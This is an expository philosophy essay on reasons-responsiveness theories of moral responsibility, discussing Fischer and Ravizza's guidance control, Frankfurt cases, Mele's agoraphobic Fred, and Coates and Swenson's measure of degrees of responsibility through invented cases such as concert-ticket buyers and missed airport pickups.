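# Reasons-responsiveness and moral responsibility in agents with narrow sensitivity to reasons

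## What reasons-responsiveness means and how it can be narrow

Reasons-responsiveness theories in moral philosophy hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if the person, or the process that produced the action, would have responded to good reasons in a suitable range of other situations. Someone who steals a coat but would have left it if the owner had been standing beside it at least partly meets a condition of this kind, while a sleepwalker who takes the coat and would have done so whatever anyone said does not meet it.

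Most of the discussion concerns the version of reasons-responsiveness that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. It fits ordinary adults fairly well. It is harder to apply to people with narrow sensitivity, who respond to only a few reasons, to only one kind of reason, or to reasons only in some circumstances.

### Responsibility, control and blame

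Being morally responsible for an action means being related to it in a way that can make praise or blame deserved or fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from obligation, as when one country has a responsibility to help another, and from mere causation. A person who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch has caused it, but blame may be out of place if they had no reason to expect it.

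The person at the switch lacks knowledge, while a person under hypnosis lacks control over the action. Philosophers traditionally treat knowledge and control as separate requirements for moral responsibility, called the epistemic condition and the control condition. Fischer (2010) keeps this division in *Precis of My Way*, a summary of his own views. Reasons-responsiveness is a theory of the control condition, so it leaves open what an agent has to know.

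The picture of blame behind much of this work comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*, which begins with how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. Hieronymi's book on the paper, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, quotes his example of one person treading on another's hand. The pain may be just as bad whether the person slipped while trying to help or acted out of contempt, but only contempt or malice calls for full resentment. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar responses reactive attitudes. They respond to quality of will, which is the regard or disregard for others that an action expresses.

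Resentment can lapse because the person has an excuse or because they are exempt. An excuse, such as an accident, shows that the action expressed no disregard, but the person can still be blamed on other occasions. An exemption removes the person from blame more generally, at least for a time, because nobody can reasonably demand due regard from them. Small children and people with no moral sense are exempt in this way. An agent with narrow sensitivity to reasons fits neither category comfortably. He may have meant to do exactly what he did, so he can't plead accident, and he may deal with other people well enough that a general exemption looks wrong.

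In *Replies*, a set of answers to critics of their book, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) describe Strawson's analysis as their working hypothesis. On this analysis, being responsible for a piece of behaviour means being an apt target for reactive attitudes because of it. They add that a responsible person isn't necessarily blameworthy. The act may be morally neutral, or the person may be an apt target for an attitude that nobody should, all things considered, direct at them. Several of their replies about difficult cases depend on this distinction between responsibility and blameworthiness.

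### From alternatives to mechanisms

On the traditional view, a person has the control that responsibility requires only if he could have done otherwise. This is a problem if determinism is true, because the past and the laws of nature would then allow only one future. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, tried reading "could have done otherwise" as "would have done otherwise, had he so chosen". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard counterexample. It may be true that a man with an overwhelming compulsion would have acted differently had he chosen to, but he still seems unable to act differently.

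The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, went further and rejected the requirement of alternatives. In his story, a man called Black wants Jones to perform an action but would rather not reveal his own involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones will decide against the action, he will make Jones decide on it and carry it out, by whatever means readers think would remove Jones's alternatives, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain. Black can predict the decision because Jones's face has always twitched before one of the two decisions and never before the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

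Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems just as responsible for it as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt's explanation is that Black's readiness to intervene played no part in causing the action. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. A fact that does not help explain an action is a poor excuse for it, so Frankfurt proposed the weaker principle that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

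Black's foresight is the weak point of Frankfurt's case. Carl Ginet and David Widerker each raised a version of the same dilemma. If the sign that Black reads guarantees Jones's decision, determinism holds in the story, at least locally, and an incompatibilist will not grant that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones may have had an alternative after all. Fischer answers that any alternative left in a well-built case is a mere flicker, too slight to be what makes Jones responsible. He concludes only that if determinism rules out responsibility, it does not do so by removing alternatives. It might do so in some other way, but that needs a separate argument. Fischer's conclusion seems about right. The dilemma weakens Frankfurt's case as a proof, but it does much less damage to the observation about explanation, which is the part that later theories adopted.

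Fischer makes the same point with a car. A driver turns right in the normal way, but the steering has a hidden fault, and if he had tried to turn left, the car would still have gone right. He steers the car to the right rather than merely causing it to go there, as he might by a sneeze or a spasm. Fischer calls this guidance control. The driver lacks regulative control, which Fischer and Ravizza describe in their *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000) as a kind of dual power. Their theory requires only guidance control for responsibility. This makes it an actual-sequence view, on which responsibility depends on how the action came about and not on whether the agent could have done something else.

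This is hard to combine with responsiveness. With Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, so he is not responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza respond by applying the test to the mechanism that actually led to the action, rather than to the agent. Jones acted from ordinary deliberation, which, without interference, would have led him to act differently if his reasons had been different. Fischer explains that by "mechanism" he means roughly a "way" of coming to act, not a separate part inside the person. Other philosophers, including David Brink, Dana Nelkin, Michael McKenna and Carolina Sartorio, have kept responsiveness as a property of agents and looked for other ways to resolve the difficulty.

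### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Testing a mechanism means considering possible scenarios (or possible worlds), which are complete ways things could have gone. Scenarios are nearby or distant depending on how much they differ from what happened. The test varies the reasons (the price goes up, a friend falls ill, somebody offers a reward) while keeping the kind of mechanism fixed. It therefore excludes scenarios in which a different mechanism, such as hypnosis or Black's potion, produces the action.

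Fischer and Ravizza deny that responsibility requires alternatives, but their theory still uses other scenarios to describe the mechanism that actually operated. Similarly, a glass on a shelf is fragile now because it would break if it fell, even if nothing could make it fall.

Keeping the mechanism fixed is difficult because Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases of same and different mechanism, and many cases are not clear. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, discuss a depressed woman who breaks a promise, and they take her mechanism to be her depressed practical reasoning. If they had taken it to be practical reasoning in general, they would have had to include scenarios in which she is well, and she would have counted as more responsive. The description of the mechanism can therefore determine how responsive we judge an agent to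 be.

Responding to a reason takes two capacities. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons as reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action. Definitions of reasons-responsiveness also refer to a sufficient reason to do otherwise, which is a consideration strong enough to justify not doing what the agent did.

A mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if, in every scenario where it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice. Hardly anyone meets this standard. The paper *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates the problem with the example of a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist his desire to steal, but steals anyway. He is plainly to blame, even though his mechanism fails the strong test on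 this occasion.

Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only one scenario in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason and does otherwise. This standard is too low. In an example from the same paper, a shoplifter could hold back only if an angsty teenager were reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye* at the café next door. He would treat the teenager's reading as a reason not to steal. He passes the weak test, but it is hard to believe that this makes him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

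Adding more scenarios does not solve the problem, because responding to several arbitrary reasons is no better than responding to one. In a 2005 discussion of the theory, Michael McKenna considers a woman who would help a man if he were wearing a Yankees hat, had just been singing a Beatles song, or smelled of garlic.

Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the chapter that sets out their mature standard, place it between strong and weak, and get there by demanding more of recognition than of reaction. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell the standard out clause by clause. In slightly simpler words, a mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if and only if:

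1. There are scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason.
2. The scenarios in clause 1 make up an understandable pattern.
3. Some of the reasons that the agent recognises are moral reasons.
4. In at least one scenario with the same kind of mechanism, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and chooses and acts otherwise for that reason.

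Clauses 1 to 3 concern receptivity and clause 4 concerns reactivity. The shoplifter with the literary teenager satisfies clauses 1 and 4 but fails clause 2. The weak-willed shoplifter can satisfy all four, because clause 4 allows any number of failures to act as long as there is one possible case of success. Fischer and Ravizza defend this leniency by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. Clause 3 has no counterpart for reactivity, so an agent who recognised moral reasons in an orderly way but would only ever act differently for money could pass.

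An agent exercises guidance control over an action only if it comes from the agent's *own* moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer thinks that if somebody installed a responsive mechanism in another person by secretly stimulating his brain, the victim's reasoning would not be his own. An agent makes a mechanism his own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which is largely a matter of believing that his choices have effects in the world and that he is a fair target for the responses of others.

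Ownership makes the theory partly historical, because the agent must already have taken responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza support the appeal to history with cases of drunkenness. Two people may be equally out of control when they act, and one of them may be responsible because of how he got into that state. Fischer and Ravizza admit that such cases don't prove that responsibility depends on history.

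The dependence on belief is more controversial. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a man named Phil who has become convinced that moral responsibility is a useful myth but still cares about other people and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza accept that, on their theory, Phil is not an apt target for reactive attitudes. They compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and has become passive about where the boat goes. The comparison is strained, since Phil still directs his life perfectly well. Fischer later wrote that he could give up this part of the theory if he had to and keep his main claims.

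### The concert ticket

Clause 2 matters most, and Todd and Tognazzini explain it with an example. Someone buys a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. Had it cost $5 million, the buyer would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy, so the buyer's mechanism is receptive to at least one reason. Now suppose that at $6 million the same buyer, deliberating in the same way, would not have recognised the price as a sufficient reason. The response at $5 million then no longer looks like an appreciation of cost, because anyone who understood why $5 million is too much would thereby understand that $6 million is too much.

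It helps to compare this person with an ordinary buyer and a weak-willed buyer. The weak-willed buyer sees that both prices are absurd and refuses to pay $5 million, but gives in and pays $6 million.

| Ticket price | Ordinary buyer | Buyer with the strange pattern | Weak-willed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (what happened) | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| $5 million | Sees that it is too much and refuses | Sees that it is too much and refuses | Sees that it is too much and refuses |
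| $6 million | Sees that it is too much and refuses | Does not see that it is too much and buys | Sees that it is too much and buys anyway |

The buyer with the strange pattern and the weak-willed buyer would make the same purchases at every price in the table, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory separates them. The weak-willed buyer recognises reasons in a sensible order and reacts to one of them, which is enough for clauses 1, 2 and 4. The other buyer fails clause 2. (Clause 3 concerns moral reasons, so prices have no bearing on it.) The difference in verdict depends entirely on whether each buyer, before the purchase, sees the price as too high.

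Coates and Swenson give a finer-grained variant, modelled on a case in the 1998 book. Eric is considering buying a Super Bowl ticket. He would count a price of $1,000 as a reason against buying it, but not a price of $1,001, $1,002, $2,000 or $5,000, so he appears to be reacting to the numeral. Coates and Swenson argue that patterns of response to reasons can be more or less intelligible, and that a person's degree of responsibility varies accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold and hold that blameworthiness comes in degrees.

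Whether a pattern is understandable depends partly on logic. The agent has to see how reasons fit together, and in particular that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger reason of the same sort is too. To explain the rest, Fischer and Ravizza appeal to an imagined interview. A third party who knows the agent's preferences, values and beliefs asks the agent about actual and hypothetical situations and tries to make sense of the answers. Nobody has to hold the interview, and the agent does not have to volunteer an account. As Todd and Tognazzini put it, the agent needs to be disposed, in an appropriate sense, to tell a story that makes the pattern intelligible.

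Suppose the strange buyer had read that the orchestra gives everything above $5 million to a children's hospital. Refusing to buy at $5 million but buying at $6 million would then make some sense, at least for a very rich buyer who cares about the hospital. The interviewer therefore has to know what the agent believes and values to tell whether a pattern of choices makes sense.

But someone with mad beliefs could also answer every question consistently, such as a buyer who thought that sums above $5.5 million are imaginary. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add that the pattern must be at least minimally grounded in reality. McKenna describes their interviewer as sane and reasonable, which provides a modest check that the agent is in touch with reality. These two parts of the test can conflict, because the interviewer must enter into the agent's outlook but also be ready to reject it. It is not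 obvious how much strangeness a sane interviewer should tolerate. Fischer and Ravizza say that the pattern need not be perfectly regular, because everyone makes mistakes, and that how much regularity to require is a matter of judgement. The theory is therefore clear about Eric but much less clear about someone whose recognition of reasons is orderly except for a single gap.

### Kinds of narrowness

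Sensitivity to reasons can be narrow in several ways, and the concertgoer can illustrate them all. First, he might respond to very few reasons. Suppose that only the price and the programme could change his mind about going. His responses to those two reasons may still form a sensible pattern, so he does not obviously fail the requirement that they do so.

He might respond to many reasons, but all of one kind. He treats anything that affects his comfort or his finances as a reason, but not a promise to spend the evening with a sick friend. If he recognizes no moral reasons, he is not a responsible agent under clause 3. If he fails to recognize promises as reasons but sees that cruelty is wrong, he satisfies clause 3, and the theory still needs an account of his responsibility when a promise was the only reason that mattered.

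He might instead recognize every reason but act only on a catastrophic one. The promise, a fever or a large debt wouldn't keep him at home, but a fire in the concert hall would. This narrowness is in his reactivity, and clause 4 allows it because a single scenario in which he would stay home is enough to satisfy the clause.

Finally, his sensitivity might depend on the circumstances. Suppose he weighs things carefully when he is alone at home, but not at the box office with a queue behind him. He has a generic capacity, which is a general power to respond to reasons. It is doubtful whether he also has the specific capacity at the box office, which would require that power to be available in the situation where he chooses. The result of Fischer and Ravizza's test depends on how one describes the mechanism. He passes if the mechanism is deliberation, because he deliberates carefully at home,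 but he may well fail if it is deliberation under pressure.

All of these are facts about an agent's counterfactual profile, the list of what the agent would do in each of a set of possible scenarios. For clauses 1 to 3, the list must also include what the agent would recognise. Some philosophers think the causes actually at work matter more than any such list, but on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, judging whether an agent has control requires getting this profile right.

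A record of behaviour is not enough to identify someone's profile. The box office's ledger would show identical sales at $50 to the three buyers in the table. If the orchestra once charged $5 million, the ledger would show three refusals. The ordinary buyer would stand out only at $6 million, and the other two would still look alike, because they differ in what they see and the ledger records only purchases. A longer record rules out some profiles but always leaves others, because untried prices outnumber tried ones and real life rarely supplies the remote situations in which two profiles would lead to different behaviour. Asking people helps a little, but their answers about situations they have never been in are predictions, and people can be wrong about themselves.

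An observed response may also be the wrong evidence about reasons-responsiveness. Clause 4 requires that the agent act otherwise *for* the reason in question, and a buyer who walks away from a $5 million ticket because his card fails has not reacted to the price. The change in circumstances may also trigger a different mechanism, such as panic at the price in a buyer who bought the ticket at $50 after deliberating. Frankfurt's story has this feature. If someone tested Jones by giving him better and better reasons to refuse, Black would make him perform the same action every time, and the tester might wrongly conclude that Jones's own deliberation was unresponsive to reasons.

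## People who would act only for an extreme reason

Clause 4 of Fischer and Ravizza's standard requires only one scenario, however far-fetched, in which the agent reacts to a sufficient reason. Alfred Mele, who also devised the case of Phil, challenges this leniency with a second case.

### The agoraphobic and the fire

Mele's character Fred has agoraphobia so powerful that he has not left his house in ten years, although his family have often tried to persuade him and have offered him many incentives. He stays in on his daughter's wedding day and misses the ceremony. But Fred fears raging fires even more than going outside. If his house had caught fire that day, he would have left it and then, as Mele puts it in a passage Fischer and Ravizza quote in their reply, "heroically" attended the wedding. The laws of nature are the same in that scenario.

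Fred passes the test. He presumably knows that a daughter's wedding is a sufficient reason to go out, and he would say the same of a funeral or a medical appointment, but not of a sale at the hardware shop. His recognition of reasons therefore forms an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral, since he thinks he owes it to his daughter to be there. This satisfies clauses 1 to 3. In the fire scenario he recognises a sufficient reason to leave, chooses to leave and leaves for that reason, which is all that clause 4 requires. If the mechanism is also his own, he exercised guidance control when he stayed at home.

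Someone might object that the fire brings a different mechanism into play, since a man running from flames may panic and not deliberate at all. But Mele specifies that the right sort of causal sequence leads Fred out of the house, and the case can easily be changed to give him time to deliberate. Suppose a surveyor tells Fred on Monday that the house will collapse on Saturday. He thinks about it all week, packs a bag and leaves on Friday, terrified. It is hard to see why this thinking should differ in kind from the thinking that kept him away from the wedding. If it differs only because this time he left despite his phobia, then weak-willed people also switch mechanisms whenever they overcome a temptation, and none of them could ever satisfy clause 4.

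Many people will still want to excuse Fred. Mele would excuse him because he is not responsible for having agoraphobia, and because it is so debilitating that only something as frightening as a raging fire would get him to decide to leave home. Strawson's account of blame gives another reason to excuse him, since his absence doesn't seem to express any disregard. For ten years he has turned down things he presumably wanted for himself, so his staying home is little evidence of how much he cares for his daughter.

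Fischer and Ravizza agree that Fred is not to blame, but they still hold that he is responsible. They compare him with two other people. One has a genuinely irresistible urge, so there is no scenario in which he reacts to a reason against it, and their theory says he is not responsible. Somebody else is manipulating the other person's brain, and he is like a marionette. Fred's urge is strong but resistible, which they think is an important difference, whatever word one uses for it. (If Fred had brought the agoraphobia on himself, they would trace his responsibility back to whatever he did to acquire it.)

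Fischer and Ravizza are right that there is a difference, but "responsible but not blameworthy" may not describe it well. Neither of their two ways of being responsible without being blameworthy fits Fred. Missing a daughter's wedding is not morally neutral, and the reason for going easy on him is that he doesn't seem to deserve blame, not that blame would be unkind or pointless, as it might be with a guilty man on his deathbed. Fischer and Ravizza need to explain how someone can have control over an action and yet find it so hard to do better that he deserves little or no blame. They point in this direction by suggesting that the drastic incentive Fred requires could help to structure a more refined theory of blameworthiness.

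### Is reactivity "all of a piece"?

The argument that Fred is responsible has a gap. Clause 4 concerns a scenario in which he has a reason he did not actually have, the fire, while the verdict concerns how he dealt with the reason he did have, the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza connect the two with their claim that reactivity is all of a piece. In a note to their reply, they apply this claim to Fred and conclude that his mechanism can respond even to the actual reason.

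The claim is more plausible than it may sound. Receptivity is the capacity to tell good reasons from bad ones and strong ones from weak ones. An agent who has done that must still turn the verdict into a choice, and it is natural to think of this as one general power that is the same whatever the reasons are about. Someone who can use it to escape a fire has it, and would need the same power to go to a wedding. On this view, Fred's failure is a case of ordinary weakness of will. The claim also gives us a way to resist the inference that people who don't react to a reason can't react to it. If that inference were sound, every weak-willed act would be compelled, and the shoplifter who knows better and steals anyway would have an excuse.

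But reasons differ in force as well as in subject matter. A jammed door that gives way to a battering ram may not open when someone pushes it with one hand. The fire moves Fred because it frightens him more than the street does. This is good evidence that he has a generic capacity to leave the house, given enough motivation, but poor evidence that he had the specific capacity to leave on the morning of the wedding, when the wedding was his only reason to go. The sentence "Fred can react to any reason" is plausible if it attributes the generic capacity to him, but the case for blaming him seems to require the specific one.

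McKenna raised a similar objection in 2000 and pressed it again in *Reasons reactivity and incompatibilist intuitions* (2005). McKenna would keep the demanding standard for receptivity and raise the standard for reactivity somewhat. As Coates and Swenson report the proposal, the agent must react to sufficient reasons in more than one scenario, but these scenarios need not form as broad a pattern as receptivity requires.

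The case of the weak-willed concertgoer, who refuses to pay $5 million but pays $6 million, gives some support to this amendment. The concertgoer's reactions are as erratic as the strange buyer's recognition, but under the original theory, only erratic recognition is a problem. A single success could be a fluke, so a person seems to have a capacity only after succeeding in several related situations.

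Mele remarked to McKenna in conversation that it is hard to specify how much weaker the reactivity requirement should be than the receptivity requirement. McKenna accepts that somebody has to do it, because Fischer and Ravizza mean to give necessary and sufficient conditions for guidance control. He suggests making reactivity as strong as it needs to be to deal with the counterexamples, and he expects it to remain weaker than receptivity. This is a sensible way to repair a theory, but it uses our verdict about Fred to set the standard, so the standard can't then support that verdict. It also gives little guidance about new cases. Suppose another agoraphobic would go out for a fire, a burst water main or a serious injury to her daughter, but for nothing less. She reacts in several scenarios, and McKenna's amendment does not settle whether they are enough.

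Another approach is to consider the strength of the reasons instead of the number of scenarios. Clause 4 mentions only "a sufficient reason", and both the wedding and the fire are sufficient reasons to go out, though the fire is far more than sufficient. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), which addresses Mele's case, distinguishes weakly from strongly sufficient reasons. Some such distinction seems necessary, because if we merely count reactions, Fred's going out to escape a fire is as informative about his self-control as his going out to the post office.

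More radically, one could drop the asymmetry between recognising reasons and reacting to them. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) treat cognitive and volitional capacities as equally important to responsibility. They also require situational control, a notion they take from criminal law, and they base all these requirements on the idea that blame presupposes a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. This explains the sympathy for Fred rather well. He knew what he ought to do, but it would be odd to say that he had a fair opportunity to go to the wedding just because he would have gone out if the house had been burning down.

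### Does the theory need the claim?

Mele thinks the theory has his two characters the wrong way round, since it counts Fred as responsible but not Phil, who regards responsibility as a useful myth. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) concedes that these are good challenges and that he is not sure what to say about either man. He argues that moral responsibility is unclear at the boundaries, and that a theory that handles the clear cases well may have some jarring consequences elsewhere.

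Fischer then concedes much to Mele, saying he would be open to strengthening the reactivity condition so that Fred, and people with equally severe psychological problems, do not count as responsible. The refined theory would have "spheres of responsiveness", and an agent who reacts only in the outer spheres, as Fred does, would not necessarily be responsive enough. Fischer admits that the borders of the spheres may be hard to locate, and he does not try to locate them. The theory would keep its main features. Responsibility would still be compatible with determinism and would still depend on the agent's history, his view of himself, and how his own mechanism responds to reasons.

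Fischer keeps the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, though he describes it as "not entirely uncontentious". He says it is consistent with the spheres, because an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. This is a significant concession, because once the difficulty of reacting can determine whether an agent is responsible, it no longer matters much whether Fred could, in some general sense, have reacted to the wedding.

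Without the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, the theory still needs evidence that the actual mechanism had the capacity to respond differently to the actual reason. Replying to another critic in 2010, Fischer described this capacity as an important part of the Fischer and Ravizza account, and denied only that it has to involve indeterminism. A scenario with a different reason is at best evidence of the capacity, and a single remote scenario is weak evidence unless reactivity is all of a piece. A stronger clause 4 would supply better evidence. If Fred would have gone out for a funeral, the birth of a grandchild and a friend's farewell party, it would be reasonable to conclude that the wedding could have moved him too. So the amended theory can probably do without the claim, but the original theory can't, because it relies on one scenario.

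### Marcia, Thomas and the airport

Some philosophers think cases like Fred's have no yes-or-no answer. Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, considers people who feel ravenous hunger nearly all the time. One of them eats a whole bag of cookies, knowing that he has already had enough calories that day. Sehon judges that such a person is neither completely free nor completely unfree. To check whether others shared this reaction, he polled undergraduates in a philosophy of mind class, giving them five options from "completely free" to "completely unfree".

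Coates and Swenson try to explain what such degrees consist in. They keep Fischer and Ravizza's conditions as a minimum and add a measure of how far an agent exceeds it. In their main example, two friends each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia explains that she has been suffering from serious but not debilitating depression and had trouble getting off the couch that day. Thomas explains that one of his favourite films was on television. He knew he was obliged to come, but he didn't feel like it.

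Marcia and Thomas both pass the minimum test. Marcia admits that she had a sufficient reason to come, and says that she has lately been failing all her friends, so she recognises similar reasons in similar cases. Coates and Swenson support this description with the writer Andrew Solomon's account of his own depression. Solomon lay in bed weeping because he could not manage to take a shower, and his inability seemed "idiotic" to him, which suggests that he still saw a reason to take one. As for reactivity, Marcia would leave her apartment if she smelled smoke, or if a credible caller told her that she would win $1,000,000 by going out for an hour, and so would Thomas.

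Marcia and Thomas differ in how much would have to change before either of them reacted. In a wide range of scenarios, Marcia would not have felt like coming or doing anything else, and it takes the fire or the prize to move her. Thomas would have come if he had felt slightly less lazy or if the television schedule had been a little different. Coates and Swenson use this kind of difference to measure responsibility in general. They consider the nearest scenario in which the agent's mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the more closely it resembles what happened, the more responsible the agent is. When they say that keeping the promise was harder for Marcia, they mean that the scenario in which she keeps it is less like what happened. The causal pressure to stay could have been the same for both friends.

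Coates and Swenson take the idea of distance from the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals. On that theory, "if it had rained, Sarah would have stayed in" is true if Sarah stays in during the nearest scenario in which it rains. Counting shared facts is not enough to tell how near two scenarios are. Coates and Swenson borrow an example from Alvin Plantinga about a climber, Dan, who reaches the top of El Capitan without falling. In one alternative he slips and a local failure of gravity lifts him to the top. In another he slips and falls to his death. The first may share more facts with what happened, since Dan still ends up alive at the summit, but we normally hold the law of gravity fixed, so we treat the second as nearer. Coates and Swenson conclude that judgements of distance have to be holistic, and they offer no formula for making them.

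The ranking of the two friends depends on what counts as part of each friend's mechanism, as well as on distance. Coates and Swenson hold Marcia's depression fixed as part of her mechanism, but they treat Thomas's laziness as part of his circumstances, so they can vary it. If they had included the laziness in his mechanism ("lazy practical reasoning"), they would have lost one of the two small changes that make his nearest scenario so near. There may be good grounds for treating an illness and a mood differently, but they would have to be independent of the judgement that Thomas is more to blame, because the measure was meant to explain that judgement.

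### What makes a scenario remote

Frankfurt's story poses a problem for any measure of this kind. Coates and Swenson imagine two murderers, A and B, whose crimes have identical causes. A neuroscientist stands ready to make A commit the murder if he shows any sign of wavering, but A never wavers. B has no such neuroscientist. A and B seem equally blameworthy, yet the nearest scenario in which A refrains is much further from what actually happened than the nearest one in which B does, because the neuroscientist would have to be out of the way.

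Coates and Swenson reply that only some similarities matter to responsibility. They say we should compare the causal chains that lead to the action and ignore anything causally isolated from it, such as an intervener who never intervenes. A's deliberation would have had to differ as much as B's for him to react to a reason against the murder, so the two are equally responsive to reasons.

This is a good answer, and it affects Marcia's case too. Coates and Swenson say that the scenarios with the fire and the prize are distant because they differ from what happened in several significant ways. But a fire can start easily. Suppose that Marcia's neighbour left a pan on the stove that evening and noticed it just in time to prevent a fire. The scenario in which Marcia smells smoke and gets up is then extremely close, judged by overall similarity, and she becomes nearly as blameworthy as Thomas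 because of somebody else's pan, which can't be right. The reply about Frankfurt cases removes the problem, because the pan had no effect on her decision. But it also means that the rarity of fires can't be what makes the scenario remote. Its remoteness must depend on how much the reason she would have considered differs from the one she did consider. An immediate danger to her life is very different from a promise to a friend, whether or not the building nearly burned down. The measure therefore depends on how extreme a reason the agent needs, which is also what made people hesitate over Fred.

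### Adolescents and other limited judges of reasons

The closeness of the nearest scenario in which a person refrains does not explain every case of reduced responsibility. Police have arrested Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each for robbing a convenience store. Each would have refrained on learning that the store had security cameras, and could easily have learned this from, for instance, a sign on the door. The nearest scenario in which each refrains is therefore about equally close, but most people would still hold Alexandra less responsible.

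Coates and Swenson attribute the difference to receptivity, which they think can vary in two ways. First, it can cover a wider or narrower range of reasons. A wine expert notices considerations about tannins that most people miss, and someone who was taught few manners may miss reasons of etiquette. Second, it can be more or less intelligible. Larry has little money to spare and sees that a Super Bowl ticket is too expensive at any price above $1,000, but he doesn't see that it is already too expensive at $500. He is less irrational than Eric, but his pattern still doesn't fully make sense. Young teenagers tend to fall short in both ways, because it takes experience to appreciate the significance of moral reasons and apply them consistently. Coates and Swenson add that teenagers also have trouble controlling their impulses, and that depression narrows receptivity as well. A depressed person,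 for example, may no longer see a sunny day as a reason for a walk. A full account of Alexandra or Marcia would therefore have to mention both capacities.

A referee raised the case of racists who seem unaware of the moral reasons to treat everyone equally, since it would be strange if this made them poor targets for indignation. Coates and Swenson answer that a person's history matters. If a man dulled his own sense of these reasons by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts when he could have seen better, his responsibility is reduced little or not at all. If his insensitivity has another cause, they accept that he is less responsible. They think a racist in the American South before the Civil War was blameworthy, but less so than a racist today, because he was less aware of the reasons for equality, and they say his behaviour displayed less ill will.

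An analogous objection to their measure of reactivity is harder to answer. Suppose a third friend is in good health but cares so little about you that only a fire would have got him off the couch. The nearest scenario in which he gets up is as remote as Marcia's, so the measure makes him only as blameworthy as she is, and more blameworthy the less callous he becomes. If he made himself callous, Coates and Swenson can appeal to his history again. If he has always been like this, they seem committed to saying that his responsibility is reduced. In the case of the two racists, lower responsiveness went together with less ill will, but this man responds to fewer reasons than Thomas does and shows more ill will. The measure depends on how much would have had to change for him to act, regardless of whether illness or contempt kept him on the couch.

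A measure of capacities also doesn't have to capture everything that makes responsibility a matter of degree. Coates and Swenson mention two other factors, how well the agent satisfies the epistemic condition and how demanding the agent's obligations are. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's theory goes wrong on the epistemic condition because it can't account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong.

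### Nearest scenario or share of scenarios

Reactivity alone can be measured in more than one way. One could ask how near the nearest response is, or in what share of the relevant scenarios the agent responds. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, for example, appeal to what an agent would do in most scenarios. The two measures give the same result for Fred, who hardly ever responds and whose only response is remote, but they don't give the same result in every case.

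In this invented example, Nora and Piet have each promised to collect a friend from the airport, but both stay at home. The table lists five scenarios in which they have a further reason to go, with invented numbers for how far each scenario is from what happened.

| Distance | What is different | Nora | Piet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The friend phones from the airport and asks again | Goes | Stays |
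| 2 | A website reports that the airport trains have stopped | Stays | Goes |
| 3 | The airline writes that the friend has sprained an ankle | Stays | Goes |
| 4 | The airline writes that the friend has lost her phone and wallet | Stays | Goes |
| 5 | The airline writes that the friend has collapsed | Stays | Goes |

Nora recognises all five reasons but finds it hard to act on anything except a friend's voice. Piet ignores the phone call, because the friend could take the train, but he goes whenever she is in real difficulty. Nora's nearest response is at distance 1 and Piet's is at distance 2, so Nora is more responsible on Coates and Swenson's measure. But Nora responds in one of the five scenarios and Piet in four, so Piet is more responsible if judged by that share.

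A compromise is to count all the scenarios but give the nearer ones more weight. If the weight is 1 divided by the distance, Nora gets about 44% of the total weight and Piet about 56%. If it is 1 divided by the square of the distance, Nora gets about 68% and Piet about 32%. Who ranks higher depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance, and nothing in the story determines which rule to use.

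Another weakness of shares is that they depend on how finely one divides the scenarios. The friend might phone from the baggage hall, the arrivals gate, the café or the taxi rank. If these count as four scenarios and Nora goes in all of them, there are eight scenarios in total, and she and Piet respond in four each. With six kinds of phone call, Nora would have the larger share, although neither of them has changed. A stable share would require a principled way to decide which scenarios are relevant and how much each counts.

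Measuring by the nearest scenario gives the same result however the scenarios are divided up, but it gives all the weight to a single response, which was also the trouble with clause 4. Coates and Swenson ask how near the response is, whereas Fischer and Ravizza ask only whether there is one, but someone with a single quirk will still score very highly if a nearby scenario happens to trigger it. Nora looks rather like that. Her result reflects the fact that she came closer than Piet to keeping this particular promise, but it shows little about how well she governs her conduct by reasons in general. It isn't obvious that responsibility for a single broken promise should depend on only one of these two things.

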